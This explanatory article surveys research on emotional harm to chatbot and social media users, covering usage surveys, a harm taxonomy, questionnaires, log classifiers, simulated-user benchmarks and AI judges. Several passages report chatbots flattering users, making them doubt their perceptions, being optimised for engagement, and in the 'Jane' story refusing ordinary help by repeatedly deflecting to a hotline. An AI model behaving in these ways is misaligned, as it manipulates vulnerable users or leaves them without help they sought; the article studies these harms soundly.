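# Psychological safety of people who use chatbots and social media

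## What counts as emotional harm to a user

Psychological safety, for people who use chatbots and social media, means that using these systems does not expose them to undue risk of emotional harm. Many people get comfort from both. Some become more anxious or isolated, or find that they cannot stop, and some families allege in court that a chatbot contributed to a suicide. ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022, and much of the evidence on how today's chatbots affect their users' state of mind dates from 2024 or later.

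The phrase "psychological safety" has an older meaning in the study of organisations. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company and defined team psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking. People in such a team expect that nobody will embarrass or punish them for speaking up. Boston University's *Psychological Safety* explains that Edmondson did not mean permissiveness or constant good cheer. In her data, teams that held this belief more strongly also showed more learning behaviour.

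Edmondson's "psychological safety" refers to a belief, while the safety of users depends on actual risk, which a person can misjudge. In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who had had bad experiences with chatbots. Many of them had gone to the chatbot because it seemed a safe space to say what they thought. That feeling is close to what Edmondson described, and it may raise the risk, since a person who feels safe discloses more and checks less.

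### How many people turn to chatbots for support

Estimates of how many American adults use chatbots for social or emotional purposes range from one in ten to more than one in four, and much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the question. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults ever use them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, about one in five use them for emotional support, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a figure of 27% of adult internet users, but its social and emotional uses also included amusement, role-play and advice on personal matters.

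Figures for young people vary even more. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 12% of US teenagers had got emotional support from a chatbot. In a RAND Corporation survey reported by The Washington Times (2026), 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had sought a chatbot's help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 37% of those who use AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, which is roughly a third of all the children surveyed. A quarter of that group sometimes feel that AI understands them better than most people do.

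The highest figure comes from a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of them use chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety. That category is broad enough to include both a child who confides in a chatbot every night and a 15-year-old in Texas who told NPR that he had kept asking ChatGPT, before a chemistry test, whether he would be OK.

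### How the systems work

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational AI made for many tasks. Companies design or market companion chatbots, such as Replika or the characters on Character.AI, as friends, partners or characters. Users mostly ignore this distinction. Common Sense Media reported in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* that 72% of US teenagers had used AI companions, which it defined as any digital friend or character that users can text or talk with whenever they want. That definition included ChatGPT and Claude, as Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) pointed out. Of the bad experiences that Chandra and colleagues collected, 70% involved ChatGPT, compared with 8% for Character.AI and Replika together.

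Both kinds start from a language model, a program that has learned to predict the next piece of a text. Developers then apply preference training. In a common version, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a second model that predicts how much a person would like an answer, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. If raters like warmth, the chatbot becomes warmer. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) argues that this creates a loop in which training pulls the model towards what users prefer, while users drift towards whatever the model reinforces. The paper bases this argument on earlier research rather than an experiment, though the first half of the loop follows almost directly from how the training works.

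A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Separate software in the product stores old messages, or short notes about them (a divorce, a sister's name, a fear of flying), and inserts the relevant ones into the text that the model processes before it replies. This is why the chatbot seems to know the user, and why something the user typed in a bad month can affect replies long afterwards.

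Social feeds commonly rely on engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by predicted clicks, replies or viewing time. In its simplest form the platform computes a score for each post:

score = (weight for a click × chance of a click) + (weight for a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose a social media feed ranks posts by their expected clicks and replies, and counts a reply ten times as much as a click. A pleasant post with a 30% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.4. An infuriating post with a 10% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a reply scores 0.6, so it ranks higher even though people are less likely to click on it. Chatbot makers can aim at similar targets. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, note that the makers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement.

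### Distress, harm and illness

Emotional harm means lasting or serious damage to a person's mental state, relationships or ability to cope. Distress is much more common and usually passes, as when a user feels hurt by a cold reply but forgets it within days. Clinical illness is a condition, such as depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, that a clinician diagnoses against set criteria. A person can lose most of their friends because of a chatbot habit without meeting the criteria for any disorder. A user can also have severe depression that began years before they used a chatbot and is unrelated to it.

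Chandra and colleagues gathered reports of 290 incidents, many of which involved distress rather than harm. About half interfered with the person's daily activities, while 43% had a barely noticeable effect. The effect passed within days or did not persist at all in 48% of incidents. It lasted for months or longer in about a quarter, and those cases are the most likely to meet the definition of harm. These figures don't show how common such incidents are among ordinary users, because the researchers recruited only people who had already had a bad experience.

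To count as harm from a chatbot, a bad outcome must also result at least partly from using it. A user who only tells Replika about a miserable week at work has not been harmed by Replika. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. They counted a bad outcome only where the dialogue showed that the chatbot's behaviour provoked or worsened it, that it arose from an event within the user's relationship with the chatbot, or that it resulted from relying on the chatbot.

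Knox and colleagues set a more demanding test. They compare the user with two imaginary versions of the same person, one who never had the AI companion and one who had a more responsibly designed one. Being worse off than either counts as harm. For example, a lonely man whose companion cheers him up but sulks whenever he sees friends may be better off than he would be with no companion, but he is still worse off than he would be with one that did not sulk, so the design harms him by this test.

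### A taxonomy built from users' accounts

Chandra and colleagues have produced the fullest classification of what can go wrong between a person and a chatbot. In the summer of 2024 they surveyed 283 adults, nearly all through a paid testing platform, who had lived experience of mental health problems and had felt some negative psychological effect from a chatbot. They sorted the answers into the chatbot's behavior, its effect on the person, and the personal or situational factors that made a difference. Seven people with lived experience, most of them daily chatbot users, then reviewed the classification in workshops.

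| Part | Group | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI behaviours (19) | Harmful or inappropriate content (7) | Harmful suggestions, misinformation, demeaning stereotypes |
| | Manipulation and psychological control (3) | Making users doubt their own perceptions, flattery, overconfidence |
| | Violation of trust and safety (3) | Refusal to help, inconsistency, misuse of private information |
| | Inappropriate delivery (6) | Emotional insensitivity, relentless positivity, replies too machine-like or too human-like |
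| Psychological impacts (21) | On dealings with AI (5) | Over-reliance, attachment, preference for AI over people, loss of trust |
| | On behaviour (4) | Social withdrawal, friction with family, stronger false beliefs, physical harm |
| | Negative emotions (5) | Distress, feeling unsupported, reminders of past trauma |
| | On identity and self-perception (4) | Shame, existential crisis, loss of agency, loss of individuality |
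| | On psychological safety (2) | Sense of intrusion, sense of discrimination |
| | On mental health (1) | Worsening of an existing condition |
| Contexts (15) | Individual (5) | Personal history, income, identity, social ties |
| | Psychological (5) | Current mood, diagnosis, expectations, personality |
| | Of use (5) | Time and place, search for advice, search for company |

The scheme counts too many things as harms. One participant had a row with their mother, was advised by an AI to move out or call the police, and concluded that nobody should trust advice from AI. Chandra and colleagues classify this as erosion of trust, a negative impact, but it looks more like a sensible lesson. Violated expectations, another of the 21 impacts, covers ordinary disappointment with a product. The scheme works better as a list of ways harm can happen. Its main strength is the column of contexts, which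 lists of AI risks tend to leave out.

Chandra and colleagues illustrate the role of context with short fictional stories that combine survey answers. In one of them Jane, who is recovering from alcohol dependence and has a history of depression, sits alone late at night in withdrawal. She asks a chatbot for ways to manage her cravings until she can see her therapist. It tells her this sounds serious and she should contact a hotline or a professional. She rephrases the question and gets the same answer. Jane concludes that the chatbot sees her as helpless and that her effort to hold out counts for nothing. The chatbot's behaviour is refusal to help, and the impact on Jane is loss of individuality. The contexts include her history, her mood, the hour, the empty flat, and her hope for something she could use that night. The story closely follows a real answer from a participant who asked for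 help with alcohol at night and got the number of a suicide hotline.

The same reply would be useful, perhaps the most useful one available, to a student who has just had a first frightening thought of suicide, has no therapist and has never heard of a crisis line. Another composite character, Alex, despairs when a chatbot recommends therapy that his insurance will not cover, and later that evening dials a hotline because he wants to talk to a person. No one could tell these cases apart by reading the reply alone. Even Jane's case is undecided under the definition of harm. If she has shrugged it off by morning, she had a bad night, but if she drinks or stops asking anyone for help, the damage is serious.

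### Harm by content, by relationship and by omission

Some harm comes from a single answer. In the survey by Chandra and colleagues, one participant described a chatbot that gave restrictive diet plans to a person with an eating disorder, who followed them and was physically harmed. A reviewer who knew about the eating disorder could have spotted the danger from that reply alone.

Harm by relationship can occur without any single harmful reply. For instance, months of sympathetic answers, each kind and reasonable, may make it steadily easier for a user to avoid other people. Nguyen and colleagues do not treat attachment or affection towards a chatbot as a problem in itself. They call reliance overreliance when it becomes compulsive or exclusive or reduces the user's autonomy, and they record harm separately, as something that may or may not follow. Their data support this distinction. They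 found signs relevant to overreliance in 63% of the conversations they analysed and observable harm in about 11%.

A chatbot can harm a user by omission, most gravely when the user hints at suicide and the chatbot continues the conversation as if nothing had happened. This kind of harm is harder to define, because calling silence a harm assumes that the chatbot owed the person a response. Knox and colleagues do not count a mere failure to benefit someone as harm. Yet under their comparison with a better-designed companion, the serious cases still seem to count, because the user is worse off with this chatbot if a responsibly designed one would have caught the hint.

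A company that withholds an answer to avoid harm by content may cause harm by omission instead, as in Jane's case. One workshop participant wanted filters to stop chatbots from engaging with medical questions at all. Another wanted chatbots to offer validation and ask a few probing questions before suggesting any solution. Chandra and colleagues do not resolve this dilemma, and any fixed rule will probably fail some users.

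### Who decides that a user has come to harm

Researchers disagree most about how to judge whether a user has been harmed. Chandra and colleagues largely rely on users' own accounts, which can reveal harms that no symptom checklist includes, such as the shame a parent felt after a chatbot's answers led them to question past choices. But people who are content with a harmful situation won't report any harm. People also seem to judge others' use more severely than their own. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, yet about half of them said in a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey that chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness.

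Clinical symptoms are a firmer measure of harm because they can be compared between people and over time. But a measure based on symptoms leaves out the person who has quietly dropped their friends and feels fine. Symptoms can also suggest the wrong cause. In the JED Foundation's data, students who used AI when in distress reported worse mental health, but its research head, Kayla Anderson, told NPR that AI use might be contributing to the problem or that students with poor mental health might be more likely to turn to AI.

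A third view focuses on autonomy, the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends. Knox and colleagues list loss of autonomy as a harm separate from any fall in wellbeing, so even a cheerful user can be harmed. Critics could call this paternalistic, since a researcher may have no standing to call it a loss when someone prefers an evening with a chatbot to an evening with colleagues. Knox and colleagues' distinction between first-order and second-order agency suggests a possible answer. Giving a cigarette to a smoker who wants one now but also wants to quit serves their first-order agency at the expense of their second-order agency. For chatbots, the question becomes whether people's use matches what they want their use to be, which can be answered without ranking chatbots against colleagues.

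That version of the autonomy standard seems the most defensible for adults, because it relies on the user's own judgement but not on their mood at the time. It works less well for a nine-year-old, whose settled wishes are still forming, or for someone with a delusion who sincerely endorses the conversations that reinforce it. In those cases a parent or clinician has to make more of the judgement.

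## How emotional harm is measured

Researchers get most of their evidence about emotional harm from questionnaires, automated searches of chat logs, test conversations with simulated users, and accounts that reach online forums, courts or the news. These sources measure different things, so a person can appear well on one and badly off on another.

### Questionnaires

A questionnaire turns a person's answers about recent feelings or habits into a score. Most questionnaires used in chatbot research are older than today's chatbots, so researchers can compare a Replika user's score with those of students, patients or the general public.

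| Scale | Subject | Sample item | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA loneliness scale, short form (ULS-8) | Loneliness | "I lack companionship" | 8 items, 1 (never) to 4 (often); total 8–32 |
| Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) | Depression, past two weeks | "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" | 9 items, 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day); total 0–27, usual cut-off 10 |
| Generalised anxiety scale (GAD-7) | Anxiety, past two weeks | "Not being able to stop or control worrying" | 7 items, 0 to 3; total 0–21, usual cut-off 10 |
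| WHO-5 | Wellbeing, past two weeks | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | 5 items, 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time); total × 4 gives 0–100, higher is better |
| Lubben social network scale (LSNS-6) | Contact with family and friends | How many relatives the person hears from monthly | 6 items, 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more); total 0–30, below 12 suggests isolation |

The cut-offs are for screening, so someone who scores 10 on the PHQ-9 has a reason to see a clinician, but no diagnosis yet. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) note in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that clinicians rarely treat the PHQ-9 as definitive on its own, because it relies on self-report. Several of its items concern sleep, tiredness and appetite, so the parent of a newborn can come close to the cut-off without being depressed.

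Dependence on a chatbot is harder to score. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that used the UCLA and Lubben scales, the ADS-9 and the PCUS. Psychologists developed the ADS-9 to measure emotional dependence in relationships between people, while the PCUS measures problematic ChatGPT use. Participants answered both on a scale from 1 to 5. Neither has an accepted cut-off that separates a keen user from a harmed one, so a researcher can report that dependence rose but not how many people became dependent.

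Phang and colleagues averaged the answers within each scale instead of adding them up. On the eight-item loneliness scale, moving one step on one item changes a person's average by 0.125. A reported drop in loneliness of a tenth of a point therefore amounts to roughly one step on one item for a typical participant.

Chatbots also create a problem for the older scales that their designers had no reason to foresee. One UCLA item is "I can find companionship when I want it", and agreement lowers the loneliness score. A man who talks to Replika every evening can truthfully agree, so his score improves although he has met nobody. His score on the Lubben scale would probably not change, since its questions concern relatives and friends. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, which used both scales, participants ended the month less lonely but also socialising less, and either scale alone would have shown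 only one of these changes.

Phang and colleagues measured loneliness and socialising at the start of the trial, but first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week. Their baseline therefore includes any dependence that developed during that week. Only 981 of the 2,539 people they recruited finished the trial. If people who disliked the effect on them were more likely to quit, the averages look better than they should.

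### Classifiers run over chat logs

A company that runs a chatbot can study users' conversations without recruiting volunteers, because it already holds them. Phang and colleagues built EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 automated classifiers that search conversations for emotional cues. Each is a language model with a short prompt. The prompt for the Pet Name classifier contains a snippet of conversation and a question about whether the chatbot's last message uses a name such as "honey" or "sweetie". The model outputs yes, no or unsure.

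The classifiers work in two layers. Five broad ones check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. The other 20 check for particular behaviour, such as a user seeking support or a chatbot asking personal questions, and run only if a related broad classifier returns a yes. This saves a lot of computing, since most conversations contain little emotion, but any cue the broad classifier misses is not picked up later.

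Phang and colleagues ran roughly 36 million classifications on just over 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading them. They concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, in which users talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of its users with very heavy users. Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The signals came mainly from the top tenth, and a small number of people had them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would have hidden this group.

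It is less certain that the classifiers detect what they are named after. The researchers checked each one against a small set of internal examples. They also compared the results with survey answers from about 400 users, and found that people who agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" triggered the classifiers more often. So the classifiers do detect something about how people relate to ChatGPT, but not necessarily harm, since someone can call ChatGPT a friend, get called "honey" and be well. The logs also contain nothing about the user's job, marriage or sleep, and the analysis covered only English.

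In one version of the method, a conversation counts as positive if the classifier flags any single message, so longer conversations are more likely to be counted by mistake. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages and its errors are independent, a chat of 10 messages has about a 10% chance of a false alarm, and a chat of 100 messages has a 63% chance. Heavy users, who tend to have long chats, would look more emotional even if they were not. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and publish an adjusted analysis. For the 3 million conversations, they used a different version that classified each conversation as a whole.

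### Why heavy use does not show cause

Heavy use was associated with signs of emotional dependence in both the logs and the trial. As with the JED Foundation's figures on students, either could cause the other, since people who are already dependent may spend longer with ChatGPT. A third factor could also cause both. For example, someone whose marriage has just ended may be lonelier and have more free evenings.

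Phang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation, so comparing these groups can show cause and effect. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes a day, so the link between hours and outcomes is only a correlation. The trial also had no group assigned to stay off ChatGPT, so if all the participants changed over the month, the season or filling in weekly questionnaires might explain it.

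Following people over time can show a change without showing its cause. For each heavy user, Phang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. The share stayed flat or fell for most users but rose for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in those users' lives explained the rise. To find out, a trial would have to randomise the amount of use, for example by capping the minutes of half the participants.

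### OpenAI's estimates and the problem of rare events

The best-known figures on distress among chatbot users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The percentages of messages were lower, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania, 0.05% for suicidal thoughts (here including implicit signs) and 0.03% for attachment.

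ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was 1.2 million people and 0.07% was 560,000. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

OpenAI wrote guides defining which signs count, had outside mental health experts review the definitions, and measured how often the signs appeared in real traffic. It called the results initial, said they might change materially as its methods improved, and published them without error rates for its detection system. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rates. If the earlier rates still held, each 0.15% category would include about 1.35 million people.

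A classifier's error rates matter a great deal when so few people are at risk. If 0.15% of a million users are at risk, a classifier with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of those at risk) and 99% specificity (it does not flag 99% of everyone else) would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag 9,985.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
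| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier catches 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk. It also flags 1% of the much larger group who are fine, which is 9,985 people, so only about 12% of its flags are right. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alarms to about 1,000 and make 57% of the flags right, without changing how many people at risk it finds.

A 12% hit rate may be acceptable if the system only displays a hotline number, but it would be a poor basis for sending police to someone's home.

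The same arithmetic affects estimates of how common a problem is. In the example the classifier flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this gives (1.13% − 1%) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.15%. Suppose the analyst believes specificity is 99% when it is actually 98.9%. The classifier then flags 1.23% of users, and the corrected estimate is 0.26%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity raises the estimated number of people at risk by about three quarters. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can have a significant effect on figures like these. Its percentages are best read as rough orders of magnitude, and a small rise or fall in a later update would be little evidence of a real change.

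### Simulated users and benchmarks

Logs show harm only after a product is in use. To find problems earlier, developers can run a benchmark, a fixed set of tests with a common scoring method. In the simplest kind, each test scores a chatbot's answer to a single question. In newer ones, a simulated user has a whole conversation with the chatbot, and then another language model, the AI judge, rates the chatbot's replies against a rubric.

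VERA-MH, an open-source test from the American mental health company Spring Health, works this way and covers only suicide risk. Clinicians helped design its 100 personas, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk and 10 at no risk (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026, *VERA-MH*). Each has a history, an age, a level of isolation and a tendency to disclose a lot or a little. A language model plays each persona, usually in two conversations of up to 30 turns. The AI judge then answers up to 35 short questions, most of them yes or no, starting with those about the most serious failures. These answers produce ratings on five points: whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and stayed within the proper limits of an AI.

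Simulating a distressed person convincingly is difficult. In early versions, the simulated users wrote tidy paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier set of ten personas. Clinicians found them mostly realistic as people with mental health problems but only somewhat realistic in how they wrote. The clinicians' ratings of how openly a simulated user disclosed risk matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. People who only hint at risk are the hardest to help, and a test cannot cover them if its simulated users state it outright.

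*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find psychological risks before a product is released. The team collected 18 reported cases in which chatbot use preceded addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. OpenAI's GPT-5 then wrote variations for users of different ages, sexes and incomes, for a total of 2,160 scenarios. In each scenario, the user's messages follow a clinical model of how the condition worsens in stages. The team ran the scenarios on four language models, and a smaller OpenAI model labelled each reply as improving the situation, worsening it or making no difference. It labelled about 37% of replies as worsening the situation. On average, the share of helpful replies rose from the first stage to the fourth, as the crisis became more obvious, so a test that skips the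 early stages would miss many of the failures. At the fifth stage, which only the homicide scenarios reach, three of the four models did much worse than at the fourth.

In this design, GPT-5 wrote all the user's messages in advance, so the user gets worse however well the chatbot replies. The method can show how a chatbot responds to someone who is getting worse, but it can't show that the chatbot caused the decline or could have stopped it.

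The newest large benchmark, *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026), tested 125 configurations of 33 models in 200 conversations of up to 20 turns. The conversations cover suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, sometimes several at once, but 40 of them involve no risk. Nearly all the configurations scored close to the maximum for clinical judgement. Scores for asking about the danger varied much more, from 22 to 93 out of 100. The researchers also found a large overlap between the language of their simulated users and that of real ones. However, the real conversations came from earlier studies that had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison provides little evidence about the simulated users at risk, who matter most here.

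Vowels and colleagues keep their test material secret so that companies cannot train their models to pass. Spring Health publishes all of its material, which lets outsiders check the test but also lets developers train for it. Both kinds of test are probably needed. VERA-MH examines only the text that a model returns, so it misses pop-ups, timers and any human reviewers behind the product. *EMPATH* (2026) describes a test of emotional-support chatbots as users encounter them, with dialogue in Mexican Spanish, whose speakers express distress through different idioms and need different crisis lines.

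### Harm that builds up over weeks

In one scenario by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, a young child called Mia begins by asking a chatbot whether it likes puppies. Later she calls it her secret best friend, then hides it from a teacher who asks why she is so tired. She turns up late for ballet because she would rather talk to the chatbot, and eventually she cries and shakes when it doesn't answer. A relationship with a chatbot can cause harm without any single bad reply, so a test that scores replies one at a time may detect almost nothing wrong until Mia is already in trouble.

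Repetition can make a harmless reply harmful, as Belli and colleagues also point out. Reassuring an anxious person once is kind, but the fortieth reassurance may be feeding a compulsion. An AI judge can detect this only if it is given the earlier reassurances too. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues deliberately withheld the earlier conversation from their judge so that its rating of one reply would not affect its rating of the next. As a result, it rates the fortieth reassurance as though it were the first. VERA-MH and K-Bench judge whole conversations, but 20 or 30 turns is only about one evening's use, and VERA-MH, Spring Health's test, rates each conversation independently of the others.

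Some researchers have begun to simulate longer periods. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) follows models through a series of simulated days as a user's delusion grows. Four raters often disagreed about what a model had done on a given day, but they agreed well on when it had begun to treat the user's beliefs as a clinical matter. This is encouraging because that turning point is arguably the most important thing to identify. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it was also developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Simulations cannot measure whether people lose friends or miss work, so researchers have to follow real people to study those harms.

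### How well AI judges agree with clinicians

AI judges agree with clinicians fairly well on concrete questions, such as whether a chatbot gave a crisis number, and often poorly on matters of tone. How good the agreement looks also depends on the statistic. If two raters each call 90% of replies safe, and do so at random, they will still agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report a figure corrected for chance, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Kappa, for instance, is

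kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance can be large. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which 80% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of only 0.59.

Bentley and colleagues had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations with the VERA-MH rubric, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Agreement was good, with an alpha of 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the AI judge and the clinicians' majority view. But the various AI judges caught only 77% to 85% of the ratings that the clinicians classed as high potential for harm, so a company that relied on the judge alone would miss around a fifth of the most serious failures.

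Vowels and colleagues report that their judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. A consensus of several people contains less random error than one person's opinion, which makes it easier to match, so the higher figure does not show that the judge is better than a clinician. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, warns against drawing the same conclusion from its own results. The K-Bench percentages are also raw agreement rates, which can be high because raters have little to disagree about. The judge reached 100% agreement on clinical judgement, where almost every model does well. It matched the consensus 77.5% of the time on the severity of suicide risk, which varies much more.

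Agreement falls further when the question is vaguer. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three AI judges on replies to users with psychosis. Their overall agreement with a human consensus ranged from a kappa of 0.56 to 0.75, but agreement on a single criterion was as low as 0.34. *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as judges of 3,000 chatbot messages. The three agreed well on whether a message called for human help in a crisis (alpha 0.80) but poorly on empathy (0.24). The low agreement on empathy is worrying because flattery can easily be mistaken for it.

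Google's model was more lenient than the other two judges. It rated its own replies almost a point higher on a five-point scale than they did, and it found failures in 9.7% of the crisis messages, while Anthropic's model found them in 30.8%. Developers often average several judges to cancel out their errors, but here averaging would mix one judge's leniency into the result. Keeman and Keeman's ranking of the judges by accuracy is provisional because it relies on a single psychologist, who had helped to design the test. The disagreement between the judges does not depend on that psychologist.

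All of this depends on clinicians agreeing on what a good reply is. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually regard as the minimum, and were lowest for suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that the disagreement came from different philosophies rather than carelessness: putting safety first, keeping the person engaged, or giving weight to their culture. OpenAI's experts did better, with 71% to 77% agreement on whether a reply was desirable, though that figure isn't adjusted for agreement by chance.

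The gap between these psychiatrists and the VERA-MH clinicians probably has a lot to do with the questions each group answered. Spring Health's clinicians worked for one company, trained together on the rubric and checked for specific behaviour, while the psychiatrists rated broad qualities on five-point scales. Narrow questions produce agreement because raters don't have to resolve the philosophical dispute themselves. If a rubric requires a chatbot to ask directly about suicide, raters will agree on whether it did, even if some doubt that asking is always wise. High agreement shows that a rule is clear, but only outcomes in real users can show whether following it protects anyone.

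### Forum posts and incident reports

Benchmarks can only test for harms that somebody has already thought of, but people on forums describe new ones, often long before researchers name them. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. They used language models to help develop 14 themes and to assign each post one main theme. The largest theme, with 176 posts, was addiction, dependency and the displacement of relationships, followed by relapse, recovery and support. Few people designing a test would think to include a user who has quit a chatbot and gone back, but this method can find such cases.

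The post counts are weak evidence about emotional harm. People join a forum called ChatbotAddiction because they believe they are addicted, so a count of its posts cannot show how common addiction is. Reddit posts don't include their writers' ages or medical histories, and one person may write many posts. In the other forum, 146 posts were about existential risk and AI systems escaping human control. Those writers may be frightened, but by the idea of AI rather than by anything a chatbot did to them. The percentages also need care, because Zhu and colleagues give the 176 posts on addiction as 14.85% of the total, which implies a total of about 1,185, less than half of what they collected.

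Incident reports, such as news stories and court filings, tend to describe the most serious outcomes and the longest histories. They also lack a denominator, and nobody has to record every adverse event in ordinary chatbot use, as researchers must in a clinical trial. People who recover quietly, or whose families never look at their phones, are left out. The reports also already attribute the harm to a cause. The 18 cases that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues collected include deaths that families blame on a chatbot in lawsuits. The team had GPT-5 label each case with the chatbot behaviour that contributed to the harm, which assumes that the allegation is true. This does little harm when the labels are used to write test scenarios, because the aim is to see what a chatbot would do in such a situation. But the labels are no better evidence of what killed a particular person than the reports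 they are based on.

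## How people come to trust a chatbot, and what its loss does to them

A person who asks a chatbot to convert ounces into grams only has to trust that it is accurate. Relational trust, the kind people place in a friend, includes feeling that the other party cares about them and won't use what they say against them. Relational trust in a chatbot tends to grow in steps. People first respond to the chatbot as if it were a person, then tell it private things, feel understood, and eventually go to it routinely for comfort.

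### Social responses and self-disclosure

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. It did not understand what they typed. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private.

Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University later studied this kind of reaction in experiments known as "computers are social actors". In one, participants worked with a desktop computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, much as people go easy on a colleague who asks "How did I do?" The response seems automatic, since people don't need to believe that the computer has feelings. *How AI Companionship Develops*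 (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites recent evidence that desktop computers have become too mundane to trigger it. A chatbot gives much stronger social cues, because it answers in full sentences and asks how the user's job interview went.

Psychologists have long held that people grow close by telling each other about themselves, first trivial facts and then intimate ones. A chatbot can take part in this exchange by inventing a past. In the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied, one user asked a chatbot for a story about its "life as a spy" and offered to listen to its experiences.

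Users often tell chatbots things they would not tell another person, according to Hwang and colleagues, partly because a chatbot is always available and doesn't seem to get annoyed or judge them. *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 paper by Gale Lucas and colleagues, supports the point about judgement. In their experiment, an animated character on a screen interviewed people. Participants who thought a computer was running the character were less afraid of disclosing things, and showed more sadness, than those who thought a person was. But Annabell Ho and colleagues found in 2018 that people who disclosed their feelings benefited about equally whether they believed their partner was a chatbot or a person. A chatbot may therefore make it easier to bring up a shameful subject without making the conversation more helpful.

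In experiments that De Freitas (2026) reviews in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It helped mainly because users felt heard. The relief returned with each day's conversation but did not build up over a week.

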